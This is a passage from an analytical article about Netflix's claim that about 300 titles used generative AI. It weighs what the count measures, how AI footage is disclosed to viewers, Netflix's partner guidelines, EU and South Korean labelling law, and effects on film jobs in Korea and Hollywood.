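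The figure is most likely a repeat of an earlier one, but the arithmetic can't prove that. A recording of the panel, or even just the rest of Lee's sentence, could probably settle the question.

A newer figure from Netflix would also help, but the Associated Press and RedShark News reported none when the third-quarter results came out. If Netflix reports about 550 titles for all of 2026, that would fit the pace implied in July and rule out 300 as a total for several years.

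### What adds a title to the count

Even if everyone agreed on the period, it would still be unclear what Netflix was counting.

The 300 titles may include unfinished ones, because the July letter covers AI use from the first concept onward. A film at the concept stage in spring 2026 might not come out until 2028, and some films at that stage never get made. If Netflix counted the work its partners did during the year, the 300 include titles that no subscriber could have watched by October. That method would also leave out a series released in January 2026 if its makers had finished using AI the previous autumn. The A.V. Club's statement that about 300 titles have already arrived on the service therefore goes further than the letter does.

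Netflix said post-production had the largest share of the AI work, but that doesn't show that most of the titles had reached that stage. Forty effects-heavy series could account for most of the work while the other 260 titles used AI only for planning.

The count probably excludes titles that Netflix licenses from other companies, but this is also uncertain. The July letter attributes the AI use to "our creative partners", which sounds like the people who make programs for Netflix, and Netflix would have little way of knowing how another studio made an old sitcom. However, Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* refers to "licensed, second-run content" and treats second-run titles as part of the company's core offering alongside originals, so "our titles" could mean both. It is unclear whether the count includes finished films that Netflix buys at festivals, or the video podcasts and shows by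 online creators that the July letter also promotes.

The biggest gap is that Netflix mentions no minimum amount of use. A series might count as one title even if a designer only generated a single sketch of a kitchen and then threw it away. *The American Experiment*, with its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, also counts as one. Netflix could report "roughly 300" titles whether the total amount of such footage was 85 hours (17 minutes per title), 50 minutes (ten seconds per title) or zero (if film-makers used AI only for sketches).

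The count is a poor measure of growth for the same reason. It rises when a production first uses AI, however trivially, but not when a production that made one AI shot last month makes two hundred this month. Once nearly every production uses AI for something, the number will stop rising even if the amount of AI footage doubles every year.

The count could also be too low. Netflix doesn't explain how it collects the information, but the count presumably depends at least partly on what productions report. Ordinary editing and image software now comes with generative features, and an assistant who uses one to clean up the edge of a frame may not think of it as a "GenAI workflow".

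### 300 out of how many

Netflix's letter to shareholders gives only a raw count for generative AI, with no total to compare with the 300 titles. The same letter includes much more informative figures for live programming, which Netflix expects to account for just over 5 percent of its content spending in 2026 but only about 1 percent of viewing hours. Those percentages show how large live programming is, and that its size depends heavily on whether it is measured by spending or by viewing.

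The best denominator would be every title that Netflix's partners worked on during the same months, finished or not. Netflix presumably has that number, but it isn't in the letter. An outsider could instead count the films and series that Netflix commissioned and released in a year. That count is a reasonable second choice but easy to misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that Netflix releases 800 commissioned titles a year, spread evenly. The 300 titles would equal 37.5 percent of a full year's releases. But the 300 had accumulated in about half a year, and they would equal 75 percent of the 400 titles released in that time. If a third of the 300 were still in production, only 200 of the 400 released titles had used AI, which is 50 percent. This last percentage is the fairest measure of how many new releases involved AI, but Netflix has not said how many of the 300 had come out, so it can't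 be calculated for the real titles.

Another candidate is *What We Watched*, Netflix's official public report on viewing hours for individual titles. It is the wrong list for this purpose because it covers everything people watched in a given period, including older and licensed titles that crews finished before generative tools were much use to them. If the list had 15,000 entries, 300 would be just 2 percent of it, mainly because the catalog is old. The units may not match either, since Netflix counted the fifth season of *Rosario Tijeras* as a separate entry in the viewing figures in its July letter. The choice of list matters because someone could quote the 2 percent to play down the use of AI or the 75 percent to alarm subscribers.

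Hours watched would be a better measure of how much AI has affected people's viewing than a count of titles. Netflix reported more than 97 billion hours for the first half of 2026. A count of titles gives a hit and a flop the same weight. By 12 July the action film *Apex* had 131 million views, more than twenty times the 6 million for that season of *Rosario Tijeras*. Netflix has not said whether the makers of either used generative AI. AI has played some part in a large share of what people watch if the 300 titles include most of the year's hits, but the share could be tiny if they are mostly minor documentaries.

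Outsiders can't calculate what share of Netflix viewing the 300 titles for 2026 account for, because Netflix has named only three of them. Netflix publishes viewing hours for each title, so anyone with the full list could work it out quickly. From 2027, it will issue the full viewing report once a year instead of twice.

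## Whether viewers saw AI-generated images and were told

According to The A.V. Club's headline, readers have already watched AI-generated content. That is certainly true of some readers, but whether it is true of a particular subscriber depends on which titles she has watched and how their makers used AI, and the figure of 300 doesn't show either.

### Planning, altered footage and generated footage

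Some productions use AI only for planning. Others use it to alter camera footage or to generate footage for the finished film. The headline is wrong for planning, right for generated footage, and arguable for altered footage.

The producers of *Billionaires' Bunker* used AI in planning, to explore costumes and sets before filming. Viewers of the series saw AI-generated content only if the makers also used AI later, and Netflix has not said that they did.

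For example, *Happy Gilmore 2* altered footage to make actors look younger. The performances are the actors' own, but software produced some of what viewers see of their faces. It seems fair to call these faces partly AI-generated, though "AI-generated content" suggests that less of the result came from a person.

Alterations can be much smaller than that, or more intrusive. The director David Fincher described several in November 2026 while discussing *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, his Netflix film starring Brad Pitt. According to Лазовский's report for the Russian site Lifehacker, *Нам что, не пользоваться им?*, Fincher used AI to combine the best recording of a line with the take in which the actor looked most convincing. The software changed the actor's lip movements to fit the sound. Fincher also expects AI to correct focus and remove strands of hair that fall across an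 actor's eyes. Hardly anyone would call a film AI-generated because of edits like removing hair. Changing an actor's lip movements is more serious, because viewers then see him deliver a line in a way he never did on camera.

The clearest case of generated footage is the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*. Anyone who watched that sequence has watched AI-generated content. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* reported that Sarandos told analysts about it in July 2025, so Lee can't have "let slip" in October 2026 that AI images were reaching viewers.

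Many shots fall between altered and generated footage. If a crew films two hundred people in a stadium and software fills the other seats, the shot contains both filmed and generated people. Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th*, which was due on Netflix on 4 December 2026, uses AI to animate archive photographs, according to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*. The photographs show real people, but AI generated their movements.

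*14th* and *Cliff Booth* reached the public after Lee spoke in October, so they aren't evidence of what subscribers had "already" seen. *El Eternauta* and *Happy Gilmore 2* both came out in 2025, so subscribers could have seen them by then. But if Lee was repeating a count for 2026, it wouldn't include them.

For 2026, Netflix named three titles whose makers used AI for complex sequences and gave no breakdown of the other 297 or so. The number of titles with AI-made or AI-altered images in the final footage could be anywhere from 3 to about 300. It is very unlikely to be close to 3, because much of the AI work took place in post-production. Netflix has published nothing that narrows the range much further.

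The headline may still be right about most regular viewers, because seeing one such title is enough to make it true. Suppose 5 percent of the titles people choose contain generated footage, and a subscriber watches 40 titles in a year. If her choices are independent, the chance that she has seen at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. At 1 percent of titles, it falls to about 33 percent. The 5 and 1 percent figures are invented, and real viewing is not random, but the example shows why "you've probably seen some" is a reasonable guess even if generated footage is rare. Lee isn't quoted as making that guess.

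### Notices and credits on the titles themselves

The A.V. Club also claimed that AI was reaching viewers "without your knowledge". The best place to check that is the Netflix service, where people decide what to watch.

The web page for Netflix's *The American Experiment* lists the year, the number of episodes, a TV-14 age rating and the label "Documentary". The description calls it a "sweeping historical documentary series" about the ideals of America's founders. It does not mention AI, although the series contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Viewers could have learned about the footage from the business press, because Sarandos told investors about it.

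It is unclear whether the end credits of *The American Experiment*, *Glory* or *Brasil 70* mention AI. The July letter does not refer to a credit or notice on any of them. A subscriber could check by watching the credits, but a credit would do little to inform viewers because it appears after the episode, and Netflix often starts the next one before the credits finish.

A credit may tell viewers little about how a film used AI. *Cliff Booth* credits a "generative consultant", according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*, which links to a comment on the film site Letterboxd as its evidence. The job title suggests generative AI to viewers already looking for it, but doesn't show whether the consultant changed actors' lips, created streets or advised on software.

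Early viewers of *Cliff Booth* mostly judged by eye whether its images were AI-generated. The film-maker Patrick Tomasso complained of "blatant and egregious AI use", and the site Next Best Picture found the AI "noticeably distracting" in important moments. Some people pointed to an odd-looking horse-drawn carriage in a flashback. Fincher had confirmed the lip changes, but neither he nor Netflix had commented on the complaints about the other images, Лазовский reported.

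People can't reliably spot AI by eye. They miss the convincing shots and sometimes blame AI for ordinary bad effects work. An artist who painted a clumsy carriage by hand can't easily prove it, and if her studio doesn't disclose its AI use, she is more likely to be suspected of using AI.

DuVernay was more open, discussing the animated photographs at the New York Film Festival and again at AFI Fest in Los Angeles, weeks before the film reached Netflix. She said the tools gave the pictures a three-dimensional quality, like that of a stereoscope, and stressed that she had not invented a person or put words in anyone's mouth. She wanted people to watch the film and "make their decisions about how they feel". That is a fair invitation to anyone who read the interviews, but a subscriber who comes across *14th* on the home page won't know there is anything to decide unless the film includes a disclosure.

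### Netflix's guidance to production partners

Netflix has detailed disclosure rules, but they govern what film-makers tell Netflix. It published them in August 2025 on its help site for production partners. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes the text at length. Partners must report any planned use of generative AI, however small. The rules also cover outside vendors, such as effects studios, including those that build their own workflow from several tools.

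A partner then checks the plan against five principles:

- The output doesn't copy recognizable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tools don't store, reuse or train on the production's material.
- The tools run in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of what the partner finally delivers to Netflix.
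- AI doesn't replace or create performances, or work covered by a union agreement, without consent.

If the plan meets all five, telling the Netflix contact may be enough. If it fails one, or the partner isn't sure, the partner has to take it to Netflix before going ahead. Broadcast, a British trade magazine, lists mood boards and reference images as acceptable uses once a partner has reported them, so planning is the routine case under the guidance.

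Generated footage is the exception because it fails the fourth principle by definition. The guidance is slightly inconsistent about whether partners then need written approval. In one passage, approval "will be required" if the output includes final deliverables, but in another it "may be required" if partners fail a principle. Parisi (2025), in *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, took the stricter reading and listed any AI material in the final product among the uses that need written approval in advance.

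On that reading, Netflix should have a written approval for every title with generated footage made since August 2025. It could use those approvals to estimate how many of the 300 titles show viewers AI images. The estimate might be a little low, because it would depend on partners following the rules. But if the guidance works as written, Netflix already has most of the information that critics complain they don't have.

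Netflix's partners need written approval before they generate a main character, an important visual element or a fictional setting that is central to the plot. The example in the guidance is a second killer doll to stand beside the one in *Squid Game*. Generated artwork that appears in a scene has to meet the same creative and legal standards as artwork made by hand, which would apply to a poster on a bedroom wall.

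A production needs a real performer's explicit, documented consent to create a digital double of her or imitate her voice, and it must follow union rules where they apply. It can't avoid this requirement by describing her to an image generator, and the guidance warns against asking for a character with "Meryl Streep's nose". Using the likeness of a public figure or a dead person also requires appropriate permission.

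Partners must also be careful with changes that affect the emotional tone, delivery or intent of a performance. Netflix's example is "visual ADR", altering an actor's lips or face to match dialogue recorded later (ADR, or automated dialogue replacement, is the usual name for re-recording lines after filming). The example concerns new, unscripted lines, whereas Fincher seems to have been choosing between readings of lines the actors already had. But the technique is nearly the same, and Netflix warns that even subtle edits can have legal or reputational consequences.

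None of the Netflix rules that TV Technology quotes requires anyone to tell viewers that AI was used. The closest is a passage that begins "Audiences should be able to trust what they see and hear on screen". Netflix addresses this by asking partners to avoid material that viewers could mistake for real events or statements, such as a fake news segment in which a real journalist says something she never said, even if it only plays in the background of a scene.

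That rule is sensible, and in some ways better than a label, since a viewer who misses the label would still be deceived. But it does little for viewers who object to AI images as such. They already know the collapse in *El Eternauta* is fictional and want to know who or what made the images.

Netflix does not appear to have announced any revision of the guidance in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the five principles on his blog in November 2025, and his quotation matches the August text (Willison, 2025). Netflix could have edited the help page since then without announcing it.

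### The European and South Korean rules

Two recent laws come closer to requiring a notice to viewers. Both make allowances for art.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, began to apply on 2 August 2026, about ten weeks before Lee spoke. It sets separate duties for companies that make generative software and those that use it professionally. The makers must mark the software's output in a form that other software can detect but the audience would not see. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in are exempt. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give the makers of tools already on the market until 2 December to start marking output.

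The duty on professional users matters more for film. They must disclose "deep fakes", which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, video or sound that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they only have to disclose that it contains such material, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A line in the opening titles or on the title's page would probably be enough, and a film-maker would not have to put a caption over the shot. A line in the end credits might also be enough, although under the Act people should also get the information no later than when they are first exposed to the material.

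This duty does not cover AI sketches that never reach the screen. It probably covers a younger version of a famous actor, because he exists and the footage looks like a real recording of him. An invented crowd is a less clear case. Nobody in it resembles an existing person, but if the crowd is watching a match that really took place, the footage may resemble an existing event. A monster attacking an imaginary city would presumably be exempt, since nobody would take it for real. The Act therefore covers both altered and generated footage, but only when it could deceive people, so a viewer who objects to all AI images would still find many titles without a notice.

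It is also unclear who would have to give the notice. The duty falls on whoever uses the software, which could be an outside effects studio, a production company or Netflix itself, through Eyeline. Another open question is whether the rule covers a series that came out before August 2026 and is still on the service, because its makers used the AI before the rule applied.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before Lee spoke in Busan. It requires AI businesses to tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI, and to label what the AI produces. If AI-generated sound, pictures or video would be hard to tell from reality, the business must clearly tell people that AI generated them. As in the EU, an artistic or creative work can carry the notice in a form that doesn't spoil the work.

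The more important limit is that the Act is aimed at AI businesses, meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. The science ministry's guidance treats a studio that only uses such tools to make a film as a user, and users don't have to label anything. So a director who makes a battle scene with a video generator doesn't have to label it, even though the Act covers the company that sells the generator in South Korea. Netflix would have duties if it offered subscribers its own generative feature, but streaming a series with a generated crowd doesn't seem to create any. The government also decided not to impose fines for at least the first year.

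South Korean law probably didn't require Netflix to label the titles Lee was talking about. EU law may now require a discreet notice on some of them. Neither law would require Netflix to publish the list of titles that The A.V. Club complained was missing.

### Whether viewers want labels

Surveys find strong support for telling people when AI has been used, although the questions rarely concern films. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. In it, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text. A little over half had little or no confidence that they could tell.

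That question covers everything from news photographs to homework. Someone might care a lot whether AI made a video of a politician but not whether it made a dragon in a TV series. Pew also asked about being able to tell whether something was made by AI, which is slightly different from asking whether companies should label it.

A survey about music is closer to entertainment. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer in 2025, and 80 percent agreed that music made entirely by AI should be clearly labeled. Deezer already labeled such tracks, so it had an interest in the answer. A larger limitation is that the question was about fully generated music, which is very different from a drama in which people wrote and acted every scene and software filled the back rows of a stadium. The result suggests that audiences would want a label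 on a fully generated film, but it is weak evidence about the films and series that Netflix has described.

Neither survey measured how people would act on a label. Respondents can agree that companies should disclose more without giving anything up. Many people who want to know would probably watch the series anyway, but that isn't a reason to keep the information from them.

Besides the polls, one argument for labels is that they would address Perkins's complaint that subscribers who object to AI can't avoid it. Labels would also protect people who made their images without AI, since viewers would have less reason to guess whether they had used it.

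The case is stronger still for documentaries, because viewers treat what they see as evidence. In 2024, viewers of *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix documentary about a murder, noticed distorted hands in photographs of the woman at its center. A producer replied that the photographs were real and that the film-makers had changed the background to protect a source. An on-screen notice could have explained this from the start.

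The Archival Producers Alliance (APA), whose members find and clear historical material for documentaries, has worked on this problem and sent its guidelines to Netflix and several other large American streamers. Antell, one of its directors, told Nieman Lab in 2024 that productions keep cue sheets listing each piece of music and archive footage they use, but were treating generated elements "as though they have no provenance". A cue sheet is a production record, but one that listed generated elements would give a studio the information it needs to write an accurate notice for viewers.

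The usual reply is that a label covering every minor use of AI would give viewers little information, which is true of a crude label. If "made with AI" applied to any production in which a designer generated one sketch, it would soon appear on nearly everything, and viewers would learn to ignore it. It would put *Billionaires' Bunker* in the same category as a film with no actors. Film-makers would also have a reason to stop reporting small uses, which would make Netflix's own records less complete.

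But the reply doesn't apply to a narrower label. Netflix could leave out AI used for planning and minor repairs, such as removing a hair, and label a title only when it contains generated footage or when AI has substantially altered a performance. The label could be as short as "Contains AI-generated crowd scenes", and it could go beside the age rating that Netflix already puts on each title's page.

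Somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial, and some borderline decisions would be bad. Age ratings have the same problem, and parents still find them useful. The extra paperwork would not be large, because Netflix already asks partners whether generated material is temporary or final and whether they are changing a performance.

Netflix may worry that a notice about thirty seconds of AI-generated background would put people off a whole series, and some viewers would probably overreact that way. A specific notice could reassure them, since "30 seconds of AI-generated crowd" is much less alarming than a headline about 300 unnamed titles.

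## Whether the savings cost jobs, and who objects

Subscribers could learn from a label that software made a crowd, but not whether a few hundred extras missed a day's pay as a result. Perkins complained in The A.V. Club that the director Kang Yun-sung talked about savings in Busan without mentioning lost jobs.

### Kang's 40 percent

Kang was describing *The Gulf of Aden*, an unreleased film about military operations at sea. The A.V. Club quotes him as saying that his team had calculated the saving "for financing" and that "it came to a reduction of around 40 percent". He expected savings from a shorter shoot as well as cheaper effects. ANMTV also reports that Kang's team made the calculation to raise money, and applies the 40 percent to the film's total production costs.

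The figure is therefore a director's estimate, and Kang had a reason to make it attractive. It is probably not a wild guess, because investors tend to remember a film-maker who gets a budget badly wrong. But he was comparing his plan with a conventional version that nobody is going to make, so even the final accounts won't show exactly how much AI saved.

Suppose the conventional version would cost 100, with 30 going on effects, 50 on the shoot and 20 on everything else. A 40 percent saving brings the total down to 60. Effects alone can't produce that saving in this example, because a production that got all its effects for nothing would still save only 30. The shoot has to shrink too, and it could shrink a little or a lot:

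| | Conventional film | AI saves mostly on effects | AI saves mostly on the shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| Shoot | 50 | 32 | 20 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

All these numbers are invented, and Kang's quoted words give no breakdown between effects, crew time and other costs. The breakdown matters because effects artists bear most of the cut in the middle column, while camera crews, drivers, caterers and extras bear most of it in the last one.

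Film workers could lose work to these savings without anyone being fired. If the cost of a shoot is proportional to its length, a 36 percent cut in cost would shorten a 50-day shoot to 32 days, and a camera assistant on a daily rate would earn 36 percent less from the film. Many film workers go from one production to the next, so they would mostly lose work through shorter shoots, and companies don't announce those losses.

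The best comparison for Kang's figure comes from a patent by InterPositive, the 16-person company that Netflix bought in March. The patent, cited in Jaden Jaebum Park's *Streamlined Guides* (2026), an analysis of the Korean content industry, puts the saving on the main shoot at "conservatively from 10-20% of total production costs". Kang would then have to save another 20 to 30% of the budget elsewhere, presumably mostly on effects. That could be realistic for a naval film with a lot of effects and an expensive shoot on water, but much less so for a family drama set in a flat. Park notes that the patent's numbers are the applicant's own and that it doesn't explain how they were calculated.

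Kang's claim is also much bolder than what Ted Sarandos said about *The American Experiment*, a series in which the halved cost applied to 17 minutes.

### *Run to the West*

Kang's previous AI-assisted film, *Run to the West*, did badly. As its co-director, he shares the responsibility for what ended up on screen.

The film has human leads, including Byun Yo-han. Its makers used AI for creatures and for scenes of action and collapsing buildings around Gwanghwamun, in central Seoul. TenAsia's *Director Kang Yoon-sung Unveils Korea's First AI-Driven Feature Film 'Jungang-gye'*, which uses a version of the film's Korean title, reports that the cast agreed at the press screening that AI can't replace actors but said it had made filming more efficient. Actors promoting a film are unlikely to say otherwise, though their point about efficiency matches what Kang later said about his next shoot.

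Fewer than 10,000 people saw the film in its first week, according to Jung (2025), in *[Gangnam Perspective] Lessons from the Box Office Failure*. That was less than one in 10,000 of South Korea's 106.08 million cinema admissions that year. Viewers compared its AI-generated guardians and emissaries of the underworld to YouTube Shorts clips. Jung, a culture editor, blames how the film-makers used the technology and their rush to put it into a commercial release, not the technology itself.

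The film can't be used to check the 40 percent figure because its cost is unclear. It does show why ticket sales matter as well as the budget. A film that costs 60 instead of 100 still loses money if hardly anyone buys a ticket.

Kang answers that the tools have improved. In 이데일리's *강윤성 감독 "AI 기술? 천지차이로 달라져…올해 기점 될 것"[인터뷰]* (2026), an interview published a week after the panel, he said AI had changed beyond comparison between the two films. He expects many more films and dramas to use it from this year on. He is probably right about the tools, which have improved quickly, but he is also promoting a new film.

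### Lost work and scenes nobody would have shot

The InterPositive patent is the most direct evidence for the critics, because it lists what the tool would replace, including background actors, stand-ins, second units (the smaller crews that film extra material away from the main cast), reshoots and distant locations. Most of these are jobs, so the inventors clearly expected productions to pay fewer people. The company planned to charge studios a share of their savings. Netflix has since taken the tool off the market and reserved it for its own partners, and may use it quite differently.

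The Korean horror film *Apartment* suggests whose jobs might be lost. *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026) reports that the studio CJ ENM shot it against a green screen in four days, with a full cast but no set or effects. Google published the article and makes the software, so it had reason to stress how little else the film needed. If the account is accurate, the film employed actors but not the carpenters and painters who would normally build the set.

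The reply is that many such films and scenes would not exist without AI. *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports an estimate by the director Park Sin-woo, who used AI to make a short film about two people fighting to survive in a ruined Seoul. He estimated that a live-action version could have cost 5 to 10 billion won (very roughly $4 million to $7.5 million). The wide range shows how loose such comparisons are, but almost nobody would spend even the lower amount on a short, so no live-action crew lost work on this one.

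That reply is much weaker for productions that already had the money. The SBS drama *Agent Kim Reactivated* opened with about three minutes of its star on a mission in North Korea, and Jaden Jaebum Park reports that none of it was filmed. The effects studio generated more than 2,000 shots and kept 289. Without that option, SBS might have dropped the mission, or it might have hired a crew and filmed in a forest for a week. Only the producers would know which, and even they may not be sure.

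Whether AI reduces total work depends largely on what companies do with the savings. Suppose a studio has 300 to spend and wages make up 60 percent of every budget. It can make three conventional films at 100 each or five AI-assisted films at 60 each, and it pays 180 in wages either way. If it makes only three of the cheaper films and keeps the rest of the money, wages fall to 108. Wages also fall if it makes all five but more of each budget goes to software companies. If the wage share drops to 50 percent, for example, wages total 150.

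Sarandos said in July that Netflix would probably put its savings into more content, which is close to the five-film case. That would help writers and lead actors, since every film needs them. It would help background actors much less if none of the five films needs a real crowd.

AI films also create some work. The magazine feature 이 (2026), in *[특집] 캐릭터는 시댄스 2.5, 대사는 클링, 음향효과는 일레븐랩스로!* describes seven Korean AI shorts, including Park Sin-woo's, that each had at least one "AI director" working alongside the regular director. One of these AI directors, Hong Jin-wook, said people wrongly imagine that the work takes a few clicks, when the team often spent all day on a single shot. Park's team based its characters on real actors' photographs, voices and movements. For an animated film about a boy and an old man at a piano, the software couldn't follow sheet music, so the makers hired two pianists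 and filmed them from several angles. According to Chen, the pianists practiced for a week first.

These are real jobs, though there are probably far fewer of them than on a live-action film. *Steelay*, a 90-minute science fiction film with no live actors or physical sets, took six months to make and cost less than about 1 billion won ($750,000), according to Baek (2026), in *[REVIEW] 'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films*. People dubbed the voices, but that budget can't have covered many salaries for six months.

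Employment figures would be better evidence than any of these examples, but they would be hard to interpret because film work in Asia was already under pressure for other reasons. Shackleton wrote after the Busan festival that money for feature films was shrinking and streaming companies were commissioning less. If South Korean effects studios employ fewer people at the end of 2026 than at the start, AI may be one cause, but a shortage of films would have the same effect. It is plausible that AI is eliminating film jobs, and the patent makes it more so, but nobody has yet shown how many jobs have been lost to it.

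### Netflix's layoffs in October

Four days after the panel, Netflix announced that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs. The reporting contains no evidence that the two events are connected.

Sarandos and Greg Peters told employees in a memo on 14 October that Netflix had to be "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources", according to ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026). CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* reports that they said the business was strong and that the company would keep investing in "high-impact areas", which meant making "focused choices". Netflix declined to comment further. The published extracts of the memo do not mention AI.

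Reporters didn't attribute the layoffs to AI either. CBS put slowing revenue growth in its headline, and the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022* (2026), pointed to competition from YouTube and older media companies. The A.V. Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026) is scornful of Netflix, and the site had attacked the company over AI three days earlier, but the article doesn't blame AI for the cuts. It quotes Sarandos as saying in late September that Netflix was "not growing as fast as I want us to", and notes that Puck News had predicted the layoffs the week before, as a response to flat streaming numbers and a falling share price.

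The cuts fell mainly on the product, technology, legal and human resources teams, and most of these staff have little to do with building sets or painting out wires. So we can't tell from the layoffs whether AI on Netflix productions is taking work away from anyone. The memo, as reported, contains no evidence that AI led to the office cuts either. AI could still have played a part, since software can now do some of the work of programmers and lawyers, and "high-impact areas" is vague enough to include AI.

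### Whether the objections come mainly from Hollywood

The A.V. Club reported that Lee and Kang said the fuss about AI comes mainly from Hollywood, but they may not have said quite that. Jaden Jaebum Park attributes a similar contrast to The Hollywood Reporter, which observed that American creative workers are "deeply wary" while Asia's industry mostly sees an opportunity. If Park is right, The A.V. Club may have attributed a reporter's observation to Lee and Kang. The two may also have made the point themselves, and the reporter agreed with them.

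The claim has some truth to it, whoever made it. The writers' and actors' unions in the United States both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and film-makers there have rejected the technology in terms that prominent Asian directors rarely use. Guillermo del Toro told the American broadcaster NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI. But he is an awkward example of a Hollywood objector, because he is Mexican and Netflix had him speak at Creative Asia that September.

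Several well-known Asian directors are experimenting with AI instead. Jia Zhangke, one of China's most admired film-makers, has directed three AI shorts in two years. He has used AI to recreate the collapsing building from *Still Life* and the bicycle scene from *Platform*, with a generated version of himself looking on, according to the Segye Ilbo newspaper report *AI와 영화 창작자… 어떤 가능성을 열어갈 것인가* (이, 2026). *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (Baek, 2026) quotes him telling a seminar in Busan, "We cannot block the arrival of AI". He thinks film-makers should try it once or twice before they argue about it.

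The South Korean director Yeon Sang-ho, who made *Train to Busan*, produced a four-part AI spin-off in two weeks and found that its characters "act quite well". Kim Sung-soo, director of the hit *12.12: The Day*, thought AI would end his profession until he made an eight-minute short with a team of nine, according to Фильм Про's *Как создатель корейского хита «12.12*, a Russian summary of a Variety report. He now plans to generate a 15-minute motorway chase for his next series.

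Yet these directors have reservations. Yeon told Baek that AI is "the sum of common patterns" and can't capture what makes a performer unique, so it won't easily replace real actors. Jia wants film-makers to think carefully about people's place alongside it. Kang raised a similar worry on the Busan panel. Baek also describes a heated debate in the industry over creators' rights. Outside film, petitioners have asked South Korea's National Assembly to keep AI-generated music off the main charts, according to the site that published Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including ‘Train To Busan’ Director Turn to AI* (2025).

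Hollywood is just as divided over AI. In July, ZDNet Korea reported that American actors and directors were moving past the argument over AI, starting and funding AI businesses and using the technology. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "AI가 영화판 바꾼다"…할리우드 거물들, 창업·투자·제작 전면에 나서* leads with Ben Affleck, who sold InterPositive to Netflix.

The producer Kathleen Kennedy has been looking for a middle position. She and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute organized private meetings between film-makers and technology companies from November 2023. *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026), by a journalist who attended the meetings, describes the group's first public proposal. The members want Hollywood to distinguish AI used as a familiar post-production tool from AI-made performances that replace actors. They call the uses they favor "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed control over what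 the software makes. Lee and Sarandos could probably accept this proposal easily.

Money at least partly explains the difference in mood. The Asia Business Daily's *[2026 K-Film] The '10 Million Viewer Fantasy' Is Over* describes a Korean film business with frozen investment and cinema admissions stuck at around 100 million a year, and blames high costs on the 52-hour working week and standard contracts. A Korean producer in that position may see AI as the only way to get a film made. The head of the Bucheon film festival calls AI "the Solution" in The Asia Business Daily's *[Culture Interview] Shin Cheol*. For a crew member, though, a cheaper shoot may mean fewer paid days under the standard contracts that protect her.

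A company can adopt a tool that half its staff dislike, so wide use doesn't prove that people approve. A survey by the Korea Creative Content Agency, which Jaden Jaebum Park cites, found that 32.1 percent of content companies were using generative AI at the end of 2025, up from 7.8 percent two years earlier. But about two-thirds of the companies were still not using it, and the survey covers the content business in general, not just film.

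The bigger problem is that the contrast mostly compares different kinds of people. The enthusiasts in Busan were directors, executives and festival organizers, who can make more films if films get cheaper. Much of the American opposition comes from unions, whose members lose work if productions need fewer of them. Studio heads in Los Angeles and Seoul might agree with each other about AI far more than with their own lighting crews.

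Even the American unions have not rejected AI outright. The actors' 2023 contract required consent and payment for digital replicas, and the writers' deal stopped studios from forcing writers to use AI but let writers choose to use it. Netflix's guidance to production partners allows for such agreements. It is unclear whether South Korean film unions want similar terms, because the coverage of Busan quotes few crew members. Asking effects artists and set builders in both countries the same questions would test the speakers' claim much better than relying on the opinions of famous directors.
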